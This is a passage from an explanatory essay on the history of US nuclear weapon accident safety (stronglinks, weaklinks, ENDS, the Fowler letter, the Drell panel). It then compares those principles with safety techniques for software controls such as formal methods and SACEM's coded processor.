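Brewer also gives the figure of 700 tests for 50 per cent confidence in one subsystem, and adds that they would cover only "one particular subset of conditions". Seven hundred tests in fuel fires, for example, would reveal little about a crash followed by a lightning strike. Donnell concludes that nobody can "test in" safety. Destructive tests are prohibitively expensive, and no facilities exist to reproduce some of the specified accidents. Even with such facilities, no number of tests could cover the uncertainty about which accidents might happen.

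A realistic test programme supports a much weaker statistical claim. If a device survives all 20 test fires, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 14 per cent of the time.

They can learn more from the same 20 tests by measuring when each part fails instead of just recording whether it passed. Donnell illustrates the thermal weaklink with a capacitor that fails at 300 °F and a stronglink that fails at 1,100 °F. Suppose that 20 such capacitors all fail between 290 and 310 °F. That range is so narrow compared with the gap of about 800 degrees between the two parts that a capacitor that survived to 1,100 °F would almost certainly contain a different material. The main worry about the capacitor itself is then a factory mistake, which inspectors can look for, rather than ordinary variation. Engineers also need the thermal-race calculations because these measurements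 do not show that the two parts will be equally hot in a real fire.

### Checking the assumptions

To predict where the heat will go, engineers need a model of the whole weapon. According to Weaver, the laboratories simulate the mechanical, thermal and electrical behaviour of components, subsystems and the complete system in many accidents. They also carry out physical tests at each level and use the results to calibrate and confirm the simulations. Confirming a model requires different tests from those used to calibrate it, because a model adjusted to match one fire test may still predict a different fire poorly. Some accidents are too complex to model accurately, and for those the tests are the better guide.

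Critics can fairly object that a model may leave out the path that matters. Earlier models of the nuclear explosive had a similar problem. In the late 1980s, faster supercomputers let the laboratories calculate accidental explosions in three dimensions instead of two. The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported in 1990 that the older models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading. The risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than officials had believed for some warheads in the stockpile. These calculations did not concern stronglinks, but a model of a firing set in a fire could also omit something important.

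The panel wanted two independent and competing teams to go on analyzing nuclear designs, so that one might catch what the other missed. Weaver's answer to the objection is that passive, fail-safe features give confidence even in accidents that "defy our expectations". That answer works well for an unexpected kind of fire but poorly for a cable that nobody listed, because an engineer who leaves the cable out of the model will probably also leave it out of the argument that the barrier is complete. Donnell ends his slides with similar questions, including whether there are "Black Swans lurking", meaning rare, unexpected events.

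A physical test can also change a conclusion, as the one on the W72's circuit board did.

The assumption about materials depends on how the parts are made. Engineers often cannot test whether a finished part will respond correctly in an accident without destroying it, so Donnell writes that they have to build in the necessary properties. They mark the features critical to nuclear safety on the design documents, control changes to them more strictly, and make extra checks on materials and manufacturing processes. A new supplier's plastic might insulate a capacitor just as well as the old one but melt at a temperature 100 degrees higher, which an ordinary electrical test would not reveal.

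Even a correctly made part may change over decades in storage. Technicians therefore take weapons from the stockpile, dismantle them and test their parts. *Stockpile surveillance* (Johnson, Keller and colleagues, 1996) reviews the history of this work for the three weapons laboratories and reports that the work, along with other activities, had revealed problems in both nuclear and non-nuclear components. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Enhanced Surveillance Program FY1998 Accomplishments* (1998) describes research on how materials age, including high explosives and organic materials, which include many plastics.

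A small sample is much more likely to reveal a widespread defect than a rare one. If 10 per cent of the weapons of one type have a visible defect, inspecting 20 of them gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one with the defect. If only 1 per cent have it, the chance is 18 per cent.

Surveillance also has to happen on time. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Energy Department was years behind on many of these tests and had no written plan for catching up. One facility had stopped testing because it lacked the approved safety study required before workers could take one type of weapon apart.

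### Reviewers who did not design the weapon

People who did not draw up the list of openings are the best ones to look for any it omits. Donnell writes that under Sandia's rules, only the designers are responsible for proving that a design is safe, and everyone else is there to challenge them. Brewer describes assessors who have their own managers and funding and report directly to Sandia's executives. They can question any aspect of safety from early design to dismantlement. Brewer hopes that this separation counters what he calls the "my baby" issue, people's attachment to something they have designed.

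In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee's panel found that two joint groups that reviewed weapons for the government were less independent. The military service that would use the weapon always chaired the group, and most members usually reported to that service. The panel saw a conflict of interest, because an officer who raised criticisms could damage his own career. It wanted its proposed red teams to be able to take unresolved disputes as high as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

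Brewer traces Sandia's independent assessors back to the department that Stevens ran from 1968, but Stevens writes that none of its three divisions had the job of assessing or certifying other people's designs. Spray's division developed the new safety concept, promoted it and advised weapon projects on how to use it. The people who understood the concept best were therefore also its advocates, and fully separate assessment seems to have come later.

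Separation can also leave reviewers without the detailed knowledge of the hardware they need to find mistakes in it. When Sandia set up a new assessment centre in 1991, Stevens was dismayed that its director came from materials research and had never worked on weapon development. He was also astonished that about 16 departments reported to one person.

Reviews do not always change the design. Donnell admits that some aspects of a weapon can never be as perfect as "assured safety" implies. In such cases, the review at least gives senior officials a better idea of what they are accepting.

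### What the numbers mean

Engineers cannot demonstrate a one-in-a-million probability by testing, so the figure may seem to express judgement more than measurement. Sandia's engineers largely agree, and Brewer writes that they base their claims of compliance on design from first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. The House Armed Services Committee's panel saw "nothing magic" about one in a million, and thought it physically impossible to confirm such a figure for every contingency. It advised engineers to identify the largest sources of risk and look for technology that would remove them. On this view, the figure is a demanding target rather than a measured probability.

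Officials disagreed about whether to calculate the risk anyway. The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees with failure data and is common in the nuclear power industry. Stevens says that Robert Barker, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, required it in a study of the W69, an older warhead on a missile carried by bombers. The Energy Department had long maintained that nobody could calculate probabilities for hardware whose behaviour in an accident was unpredictable. The study nevertheless supported the department's concern that the W69 was not safe enough.

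In 1994 Stevens objected to a draft report by an Energy Department working group because he thought it would replace Sandia's methods with probabilistic assessment. He feared that officials would rely less on specialists who knew the hardware. The House panel had been more favourable to probabilistic assessment and thought ENDS was well suited to it. The panel also valued fault trees for comparing procedures, such as moving weapons by air, rail, road or water.

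These positions conflict less than they seem to. An exclusion region leaves few enough paths for an analyst to follow, but the probability assigned to each stronglink still rests partly on judgement. If that probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the total risk will be wrong too, but a comparison of two routes that uses the same figure for both may still be sound.

### Forgetting why a part is there

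A passive part keeps working even if nobody remembers its purpose, but a redesign could then make the weapon less safe. An engineer who does not know why a capacitor has a low melting point may choose a more heat-resistant one to improve reliability.

Sandia's engineers have had to recover this kind of knowledge. Weaver reports that the laboratories lost much of their experience after they stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s. When work began on the W76-1 in the following decade, new engineers had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices before they could develop their own safety design. Weaver warns that others could repeat old errors or overlook a hazard, though he does not say that these engineers made a dangerous mistake. He recommends that each laboratory keep detailed records and a competent workforce.

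For each weapon, Sandia now writes a nuclear safety specification, which Donnell describes as a detailed explanation of how the safety features work together. Such a document helps only if people can find it. When Stevens wrote his history, he could not find any list of the guidelines he had issued for developing the new approach, so he reconstructed them from memory. He also recalls that, after he retired, the office of the Secretary of Energy called to ask what he knew about Denmark's involvement in the Thule accident. He suggested looking in Sandia's nuclear safety files, which the Department of Energy in effect already owned, and staff there quickly found the report the office needed.

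## Getting the design adopted in the US stockpile

Sandia's engineers had the basic idea of ENDS by mid-1969. The first weapon with it entered the stockpile in 1977, work on modifying older weapons did not start until 1984, and at the beginning of 1990 nearly half of US nuclear weapons still lacked it. Some of this delay had technical causes, such as old firing sets with no room for a stronglink. But for much of that time the engineers knew what to build and struggled to get others to agree to it and pay for it.

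### The Army's objection to another switch

In the late 1950s Stevens was working on the W49, a warhead for the first US long-range missiles. John Foster of the Livermore laboratory had recently seen a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently in an unauthorized test. Stevens suspects this incident led to the idea of putting environmental sensing devices in warheads.

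The Army planned to use the W49 on its Jupiter missile. The Army's own design agency, Picatinny Arsenal, supplied the "adaption kit", the equipment that connects a warhead to its missile and helps arm it. Sandia first proposed devices that would respond as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. Captain Samuel Skemp, the Army's project officer, objected that the devices might interfere with the kit at the most critical moment of the flight.

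Sandia had no time for a long dispute, so Stevens and his colleagues turned the devices around to make them respond to the launch instead. They also dropped the name "trajectory sensing" devices, which suggested arming more than safety. The Air Force's safety study group endorsed the devices, and by August 1959 the Air Force had kits for adding them to its warheads. The Army never accepted that they were needed.

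The Army's worry about reliability was reasonable. Around the same time, a Livermore physicist hurriedly designed a mechanical safety device for a Navy warhead. Engineers tested it in ordinary air, but the finished weapon contained no oxygen, and the sliding metal parts became too stiff for the spring-driven motor to move. Sandia found the fault only by testing weapons from the stockpile. The repair was expensive, and Stevens writes that the Navy did not soon forgive the mistake.

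### A safety group that could only persuade

Safety reforms met resistance within Sandia too. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, the engineer who later studied accident environments, wrote a paper calling for them. Managers withdrew it and told him to support his views with specific cases. By 1967 he had rewritten it, but his department manager, Bob Peurifoy, declined to approve publication after the new version was judged to have too little evidence for its conclusions. In 1966, however, Peurifoy had himself suggested improving safety by replacing the plain 28-volt arming signal with a unique one.

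Jack Howard, the vice president for weapon development, sent Brumleve's report to selected reviewers and then called a meeting of managers in early 1968. This led to the safety department that Stevens ran from July. Stevens remembers offering Howard to disband the group if, with about six engineers and two years' funding, it didn't find an approach that was better by orders of magnitude. He is not sure that Howard ever agreed.

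Wolfgang calls the 1968 organization the Independent Safety Assessment Group, a name that suggests more authority than the department had. According to Stevens, some senior managers saw it as a "conscience and police function", but his policy left each weapon project responsible for safety, so his staff could only recommend a better design.

They also had few new weapons in which to try their ideas. In 1968 the laboratories therefore began Project CRESCENT, a study of a bomb that would survive the worst accidents. A case strong enough to protect the explosive made the bomb several inches wider and heavier, which Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not accept. The electrical work was more useful because it produced a safety switch that responded only to a series of pulses, and new aircraft equipment to send them.

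Sandia's findings had more effect when they threatened the schedule of an important programme. By 1972 the Army's safety committee had made about a hundred recommendations on the Safeguard antimissile system, most of which had not been carried out. That year the committee concluded from Sandia's evidence on damaged circuits that the adaption kit did not meet the safety standard. The Army appealed to Carl Walske at the Pentagon, who ordered a special assessment. Jack Hickman of Sandia then found that a single electrical fault could launch one of the system's missiles. Engineers corrected the fault. For problems they could not solve in time, they relied on a rule that crews must not connect the warhead until the missile was about to be lowered into its silo.

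### The Fowler letter

In September 1973 Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development, under vice president Glenn Fowler. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile in light of the burn tests and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He proposed adding ENDS to four older types of bomb: the B28, B43, B57 and B61-1.

A Sandia engineer presented the plan to the laboratory's top managers on 1 February 1974. Stevens, who appears to rely on other people's accounts, says the reactions ranged from indifference to opposition. The main opponents were Tom Cook, who ran Sandia's California laboratory, and Al Narath, who ran research. They argued that a retrofit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Their view prevailed. Although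 Howard had set up the safety group, he apparently said nothing.

In April, Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to General Ernest Graves, who directed military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. He listened but offered no support, so they decided to put their concerns on the record. Fowler did so in a letter to Graves dated 15 November 1974, although a later page of Stevens's history misprints the year as 1984.

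The letter proposed a joint programme with the Defense Department from 1975 to 1985. The government would retire seven types of air-delivered weapon or retrofit them with stronglinks, weaklinks and exclusion regions, and it would replace four other types with new weapons. In the meantime, Sandia wanted the Secretary of Defense told about the risk of keeping these weapons on quick-reaction alert, meaning loaded on aircraft ready to take off. It also wanted such alerts limited to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

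Some people in the Pentagon called this the "Halloween letter" because of the shock it gave Don Cotter. Cotter had asked for the first sensing device while at Sandia in 1955, and he now held Walske's former post as chairman of the Military Liaison Committee. He and Graves visited Sandia to see the burned circuit boards and, by Stevens's second-hand account, reacted angrily. Stevens describes the official response as mostly an attempt to delay by asking for detailed studies.

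In the main study, which Cotter's committee approved on 6 May 1975, technical groups from the three services and the commission's successor agency reviewed the whole stockpile. Stan Spray and Jay Grear of Sandia persuaded them to use a single definition of modern safety, a common scale for rating hardware, and an index that combined the severity and likelihood of each accident. Even Stevens praises the quality of this work.

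Wolfgang lists three options from the review: ending airborne alert, retrofitting weapons or retiring them. Airborne alert had already ended in 1968, so either the first option dates from an earlier stage of the work or he means the ground alert that worried Fowler.

The first weapon with ENDS, the Air Force's B61-5 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. It was a new version of the B61, so it did not make the older weapons named in Peurifoy's proposal any safer.

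### Was it reasonable to wait?

The best argument against a retrofit was that airborne alert, the most dangerous practice, had already ended. To use invented figures, if ending it cut serious accidents from one a year to one every ten years, the annual risk of a detonation would fall tenfold without modifying any weapons.

The accident record after 1968 supports this argument. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee's panel on weapon safety found that no accident had scattered plutonium since airborne alert ended, and that none had ever produced a nuclear yield. Officials could reasonably ask why they should spend heavily on old bombs, and risk introducing new faults, when accidents had become much rarer.

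The weakness in the argument is that nobody knew the chance that an old weapon would detonate in a fire, and after Sandia's burn tests there was no longer reason to assume it was tiny. Having fewer accidents also did not bring a weapon within Walske's limit, because that limit applies to the chance of detonation once an accident has happened.

Waiting for new weapons avoided work on bombs that would soon be retired. Weaver confirms that ENDS mostly spread this way, one weapon at a time. But from 1977 to the beginning of 1990, the share of the stockpile with ENDS grew by only about four percentage points a year. At that rate, the whole stockpile would not have had ENDS until about 2002. Meanwhile, the old weapons stayed in service, some of them on alert.

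### Damascus, 1980

An accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 is relevant to several of these arguments. According to Weaver, an Air Force repairman dropped a heavy socket from a wrench in the silo of a Titan II missile. It fell about 70 feet, bounced and hit the missile, and one of the pressurized tanks began to leak fuel. The vapour exploded more than eight hours later, killing one person and seriously injuring others. Searchers found the warhead in one piece, and no radioactive material had escaped.

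The Titan II dated from the early 1960s, and the government did not begin modifying older weapons until 1984, so the missile's warhead cannot have had ENDS. Its survival of a violent explosion gave supporters of the existing designs only weak evidence of safety. By the arithmetic used earlier for tests, one accident without a detonation shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a detonation in such an accident was below 95 per cent. There is also no evidence here that the warhead came close to detonating.

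The accident is better evidence of where the danger lay. It happened underground during routine maintenance, 12 years after airborne alert ended, so keeping bombers on the ground had not removed the risk of violent accidents. It also involved a missile. Fowler's letter had concentrated on weapons carried by aircraft, and his programme would have left this warhead unchanged.

### The Drell panel

The government had a Stockpile Improvement Program for bringing older weapons up to modern standards, but the House Armed Services Committee's panel found that it had progressed slowly because new weapons took priority within a limited budget. In 1985, a presidential task group under William Clark said the technical means of improving safety had existed since 1973 and called it "distressing" that modifications had begun only in 1984. In 1988, an Energy Department review under Gordon Moe concluded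 that "attention to safety has waned".

Public concern about particular weapons led Congress to ask for an independent review in 1990. The panel's members were the physicist Sidney Drell, who chaired it; Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate in physics; and John Foster, who had seen the technician with the meter some 30 years earlier. They started from the Clark and Moe studies, received briefings and visited a submarine base and an Air Force base. They put their detailed assessment of each weapon in a classified chapter.

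The published part, from December 1990, reports that 52 per cent of the stockpile had ENDS at the start of that year. The other weapons did not meet the official safety criteria and were waiting for retirement or modification. Only 25 per cent of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Ordinary high explosive may detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind has to hit at roughly 1,200 to 1,300.

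Among weapons without ENDS, the panel was most concerned about the W69 warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers. A fire could start while crews practised starting a bomber's engines, or another aircraft could crash into a loaded bomber near the runway. Either accident might scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear detonation. People had been raising concerns about the missile since 1974. The Secretary of Defense took it off alert bombers in June 1990, after the problem became public.

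The panel's main concern about a newer weapon, the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile, was that if the missile's rocket motor exploded during loading, fragments might set off the warheads' explosive. This risk had little to do with stronglinks. It arose because the warheads contained ordinary high explosive and sat around a motor whose propellant could detonate. Officials had chosen ordinary explosive in 1983 because the insensitive kind is heavier for the same energy. Using insensitive explosive would have meant smaller yields, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

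A safer propellant in that motor would also have reduced this risk, and would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. Crews could also have attached the warheads after loading the missile into the submarine, which would have removed this particular danger without changing the design. The panel wanted an immediate policy review, with better data, to decide whether to redesign the missile, but did not call for its withdrawal.

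The panel was more definite about the stockpile as a whole, recommending that every weapon have ENDS and that every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft also have insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit, a nuclear core designed to contain its plutonium in a fuel fire. It saw "no technical reasons" for delay. It also thought that taking a weapon off alert was not enough if the military kept it in reserve, because crews would have to load it in a crisis, when accidents might be more likely.

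Some changes came quickly. By the time the panel reported, engineers had modified certain nuclear artillery shells, and the panel praised this as an exemplary response. In 1991 the Defense and Energy Departments issued a joint policy statement on weapon safety and security, as the panel had recommended. In a televised address that September, President George H. W. Bush took strategic bombers off alert and announced the withdrawal of ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Taking the bombers off alert ended the practice Fowler had warned about, though bombs without ENDS could still be in storage.

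In July 1991, Congress also received an assessment from Ray Kidder of Livermore that covered both weapon safety and the nuclear tests it might require. The two are connected because engineers can change a firing set without a nuclear test, but a new explosive or pit might require one, since it changes the part that produces the nuclear yield.

### Technical and organizational causes of delay

The panel described ENDS as relatively simple and inexpensive, while Weaver calls the retrofits "drastic and expensive". They can both be right, because adding stronglinks to a new design costs far less than reopening thousands of finished weapons, some of which have no space for them. The aircraft also needs equipment that can send the unique signal. Insensitive explosive takes up more room, which is scarce in an artillery shell only 155 millimetres wide.

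These difficulties explain why a retrofit would have taken years, but not why it started so late. The B61-5 showed by 1977 that ENDS was ready for use in a bomb, yet no one modified an older weapon until seven years later. The same agencies acted quickly on the Safeguard system and the artillery shells, when a problem threatened a deadline or had their full attention, so much of the delay after 1977 was probably organizational.

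One cause was divided responsibility. The Energy Department and its predecessors designed the weapons and were responsible for their safety, but the military used them and set the requirements. Official policy asked for the most safety "consistent with operational requirements", which allowed a service to refuse a safety feature that reduced range or readiness.

Agencies also competed for work. In 1975 an Army board chose Sandia's arming systems for both versions of the planned Pershing II missile. A higher authority under Skemp, by then a colonel, overruled the board on one version and gave the work to Picatinny, citing safety. Stevens considers that argument flimsy, but his own laboratory, Sandia, had lost the contract.

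Meanwhile, fewer senior officials were concentrating on the problem. In 1977 Cotter cut his committee's nuclear safety staff from three officers to one to save money. By 1990 the Pentagon's chief adviser on nuclear weapons reported to the Secretary through three layers of management and was also responsible for chemical and biological defence. The equivalent post at the Energy Department had been vacant, or filled only temporarily, for more than three years. The panel wanted both officials to have direct access to their Secretaries.

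The laboratories were also partly responsible. Sandia's managers had rejected Peurifoy's plan before anyone in the Pentagon saw it, and Weaver writes that both the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories were reluctant to pay for retrofits. Most of the detailed evidence about these disputes comes from Stevens, who advocated ENDS. The panel's findings support his account of slow progress, but not necessarily his view of people's motives.

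### From retrofits to life extension

The United States retired many weapons and stopped designing new ones after the Cold War, but the panel's first recommendation still took years to carry out. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood were still describing old weapons in the stockpile that had no unique-signal stronglinks. In 2014 Weaver asked what remained to be done if every weapon now had ENDS and met the Walske criteria, but he did not assert that they all did, and he gave no date for the retirement of the last weapon without ENDS.

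The main way to improve safety is now the life-extension programme, in which engineers replace ageing parts and update the safety design while they have the weapon open. The record for some individual weapons is:

| Weapon | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| W49 missile warhead | 1959 | The Air Force received kits for adding sensing devices. |
| B61-5 bomb | 1977 | The first weapon with ENDS entered the stockpile. |
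| W69 on the SRAM-A missile | 1990 | The missile came off bomber alert without having received ENDS. |
| W76-1 submarine missile warhead | by 2013 | It was in production with one electrical and one magnetic stronglink. |
| W88 submarine missile warhead | 2025 | The factory finished a modernized version, with stronglinks in the plans. |
| B61-12 bomb | by 2026 | Production ended on a version planned with new stronglinks and weaklinks. |

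Many specialists came to see the problem as largely solved. In December 2012 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists held a workshop on weapon safety and security. According to the summary that Weaver quotes, most participants were not very worried about the safety of existing warheads, and one said it "is not something I lose sleep over". They worried more about cost, command and control, and security threats such as cyberattacks. This was an expert judgement about the weapons and does not show that accidents had stopped.

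In 2008, for instance, a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman III missile silo in Wyoming to investigate a faulty sensor and found that a fire had gone unnoticed there five days earlier. Hydrogen leaking from a battery charger, poor ventilation, a flammable shotgun case and large amounts of duct tape had all contributed to it. The fire destroyed cables leading to the missile but left the warhead undamaged.

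The current question is how much to pay for safety beyond ENDS. Weaver reports that officials set aside more ambitious safety proposals for the B61-12 because of cost and development time. He expected the same in later programmes, since a major change may need more research than any one programme can afford. Most refurbished weapons also have to reuse old nuclear parts, and the United States no longer conducts the explosive tests that might confirm a new design.

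Officials who decline these features have a better case than those who refused retrofits in 1974, because the weapons already have ENDS and further spending might reduce a small risk only slightly. But a feature that is not ready when a programme begins may have to wait decades for the next programme. Sandia therefore funds some long-term safety research separately from individual weapons. The Energy Department's order of August 2026 also requires research into improvements beyond ENDS, but does not oblige any warhead programme to adopt the results.

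## Trying to build a stronglink in conventional software

Many machines outside the nuclear stockpile also have to act when ordered and never otherwise. *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* (Covan and Cooper, 1998) applies isolation, inoperability and incompatibility to the controls of a gas furnace and contrasts the result with conventional practice. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026), a Sandia paper from July, gives other examples, such as opening the outer door of a space station's airlock or releasing a roller coaster's safety restraint. Either action could kill someone if it happened too early.

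Computers control many such machines, so a program that could act as a stronglink would be useful. Nuclear weapons offer no precedent, because their computers only carry the unique signal, and a metal mechanism checks it.

### Four questions to ask

Anyone who claims that a program works as a stronglink should be able to answer four questions, which follow from the principles of ENDS:

- Does it stay safe when its processor, memory and power supply behave wrongly?
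- Can an accident supply the input that enables it?
- When it fails, does it fail safe and stay that way?
- Is it independent of the safeguard it is paired with?

A single-try mechanical stronglink, paired with one of a different type, does well on all four.

Now suppose that a furnace's computer opens the gas valve only if it receives a code that matches one in its memory. Radiation or electrical noise can flip a bit, the 0 or 1 in which a computer holds its data and instructions. Williams describes two ways in which one flipped bit could open the valve:

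- In a "jump-ahead" fault, the bit is part of an address that tells the processor where to find its next instruction. The processor carries on from the wrong place, which may be just after the comparison of the codes.
- In a "wrong path" fault, the bit is the one that records whether the codes matched. The processor then acts as if they had.

A longer code would not help, because both faults skip the comparison. Adding more checks in a row may not help either. If a single bit from the last check controls the valve, an error that flips that bit can open the valve regardless of the earlier checks.

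The stored code is also a hazard, because a faulty data transfer could submit it for comparison as if it had just arrived. Sandia's engineers kept the unique signal's pattern out of the communication channel for the same reason.

Permanent lockup is hard to achieve in software because a program has no physical parts that can melt or jam. If it records in memory that it has locked, a restart or another flipped bit may erase the record. Engineers could have the program blow a fuse, but then the lockup would be permanent because of the hardware, not the software.

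A program can also fail on sound hardware because of a programming error. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for protection that hardware interlocks had provided in earlier models. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The same computer controlled the beam and checked that it was safe, so there was no independent safeguard to stop the beam when the software was wrong.

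### What a proof about a program covers

Engineers can remove many programming errors with formal methods, which use automated logic to prove properties of a mathematical model of a system. *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints*, a set of Sandia slides by Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015), describes two main kinds of tool. A person guides a theorem prover through a logical argument, while a model checker examines every state the model can reach. Either could show, for instance, that the furnace program never opens the valve before the right code arrives, which no practical number of tests could establish.

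There is good evidence that formal methods reduce errors. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions for the processor, and its developers built it inside a theorem prover. Random tests of C compilers found hundreds of errors in mainstream products and none in CompCert's core.

However, a proof covers only the requirements written down, and it applies only to the model. A typical model assumes that memory keeps a value until the program changes it. In a fire that may not be true, and the proof, though still mathematically correct, would no longer describe the machine.

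This matters more for a computer than for a stronglink because a small change in a computer can have a large effect. A slightly worn steel tooth is usually only slightly weaker, but one flipped bit can send a program down a completely different path. Mayo and colleagues call typical digital designs "chaotic" in this sense.

They illustrated the problem with networks of 20 simple elements, each of which switched between 0 and 1 according to its inputs. They selected networks that correctly added two one-bit numbers and then introduced errors in 1 per cent of the bits. Networks with an average of fewer than two inputs per element tended to settle down after an error, while errors spread in networks with an average of more than two.

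They then used a model checker to find out how a single flipped bit could affect one network of each kind during a 20-step calculation. An error at any step could corrupt the chaotic network's answer, but only an error in the last five steps could corrupt the stable network's.

Two ordinary logic gates can do the same addition, so these results are only suggestive for real processors. They support the idea that restricting how the parts of a digital system affect each other can make it more tolerant of errors. But even the stable network was vulnerable to errors just before it produced its output, because no time was left to correct them. A chain of software checks is similarly vulnerable at its last bit.

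Mayo and colleagues also suggest that designing a system for formal analysis makes it more robust against failures that nobody analyzed. Their evidence includes LLVM, another compiler, which engineers partly analyzed after building it and which seems no more robust than other compilers. This hypothesis concerns design habits and gives no assurance about how software would behave on a burning circuit board.

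Sandia continues to work on the problem. In *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues write that digital controls for nuclear weapons need more assurance than commercial and academic tools provide, including assurance that they will fail safe in accidents. They consider it an advantage that the devices are often simpler than those used elsewhere. In *Demonstration of Model-Based Design for Digital Controller Using Formal Methods*, Mayo, Morris Wright and colleagues describe a way to analyze a controller exhaustively, both as a state diagram and as C code.

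Slides by Armstrong (2023) extend this to models of the processor and of the electrical and mechanical parts around it, each of which has to agree with a model of the whole system. Engineers make fewer assumptions about the hardware when they model more of it. They still have to decide which kinds of damage to include, and Sandia created the exclusion region because nobody could list every kind.

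### Why more tests or more programs are not enough

Testing cannot fill the gap. In their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods would require an exorbitant amount of testing. By the same arithmetic as for weapon parts, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a program fails dangerously at most once in a billion hours. That is some 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand computers running at once. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about reliability.

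Engineers might instead copy Sandia's use of two subsystems. Separate teams could write two programs from the same specification, and the machine would act only if both agreed. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, the two would rarely fail together.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reject this reasoning. They argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it. Engineers would need the same three billion hours of testing to show directly that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours.

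Independence is easier to test when programs fail more often. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written programs on a million tests. The programs failed on the same tests more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, a French paper on critical computer systems, offers one explanation, which is that separate teams may choose similar solutions because they share a culture. Schön does not recommend the method, which is also expensive.

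He is more positive about using different processors. Early versions of Intel's Pentium chip made errors in some calculations, and another manufacturer's chip would have been extremely unlikely to make the same errors. The two processors still need separate power supplies and inputs, or one fault could affect both.

### The coded processor

French railway engineers found a way to check whether a computer is executing its program correctly without predicting how it might go wrong. In the 1980s, line A of the RER, the Paris regional railway, was full. Its operator, RATP, wanted to run trains closer together than traditional signalling allowed, which required computers on the trains and beside the track. A wrong output from this system could let one train run into another. Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, calls the system, SACEM, the first safety-critical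 computing system in railways.

SACEM uses a technique called the coded processor, which Schön compares to casting out nines, an old way for schoolchildren to check multiplication. A pupil divides each number by nine, multiplies the remainders, and checks that their product leaves the same remainder as the answer when divided by nine. For 47 × 86, the remainders are 2 and 5. Their product is 10, which leaves 1, and so does the correct answer, 4,042. A wrong answer of 4,052 would leave 2, revealing the mistake.

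The coded processor does something similar with a much larger number than nine, called the key, or A. Each variable in the program has two parts, its ordinary value and a code. Besides the remainder, the code includes a signature that identifies the variable and a date that identifies the current cycle of the program. In a simplified form, the two parts always satisfy

(value + code) mod A = signature + date,

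where "mod A" means the remainder after division by A.

In an example with invented numbers, A is 97 and the date is 3. The program has to add two variables, one with a value of 30 and a signature of 12, the other with a value of 50 and a signature of 25. Their codes are 82 and 75, since dividing 30 + 82 by 97 leaves a remainder of 15, which is 12 + 3, and dividing 50 + 75 by 97 leaves 28, which is 25 + 3.

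The processor adds the values to get 80. It then adds the codes and subtracts the date once, because both codes contain it. This gives 154, which leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 97. The signature of the result should be 12 + 25 = 37, so the check should give 37 + 3 = 40. The table shows the effects of various processor errors.

| What the processor does | Value | Code | (Value + code) mod 97 |
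|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 80 | 57 | 40 |
| Gets the sum of the values wrong | 81 | 57 | 41 |
| Adds the first variable to itself | 60 | 64 | 27 |
| Uses the second variable from the previous cycle | 80 | 56 | 39 |

In the last two cases the processor adds correctly but uses the wrong data. The remainder alone would not reveal this, so the code also needs a signature and a date.

The correct result is 40 whatever the two values are. Engineers can therefore work out the expected signature in advance, without knowing where the train will be or how fast it will be going. The complete system works as follows:

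1. Before the train enters service, a software tool reads the source code and calculates the signature that the program should produce. Engineers store it in a read-only memory outside the processor.
2. On the train, special hardware converts the inputs, such as speed and distance, into coded form.
3. The processor runs the program on both parts of every variable and sends out a signature with the current date. Further codes reveal whether it has taken a wrong branch in the program.
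4. A fail-safe device called the dynamic controller compares this signature with the stored one and checks the date against a fail-safe clock.
5. If they agree, power can reach the outputs that allow the train to proceed. If they do not, the hardware puts the system in a restrictive state, which may mean applying the emergency brakes.

The software tool works separately from the compiler. If the compiler mistranslates the program, the signatures will almost certainly not match. Chartier notes that engineers therefore do not have to qualify the compiler specially.

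### How it compares with a unique signal

The coded processor and the unique signal rely on the same strategy. In both, equipment that nobody can fully analyze has to produce something that it is very unlikely to produce by accident, and a simpler device outside it decides whether to let energy through. But they provide evidence of different things:

| | Unique signal | Coded processor's signature |
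|---|---|---|
| What it indicates | Someone intends to use the weapon. | The computer is running the program as written. |
| When it arrives | Once, when the crew arms the weapon or launches it | In every cycle of the program |
| What checks it | A mechanical discriminator | The dynamic controller |
| What an error does | It jams a single-try stronglink. | It removes power from the outputs. |
| Estimated chance of a false match | 1.2 in 10 million, if each event depends only on the last | About one in 4 billion, with a 32-bit key |

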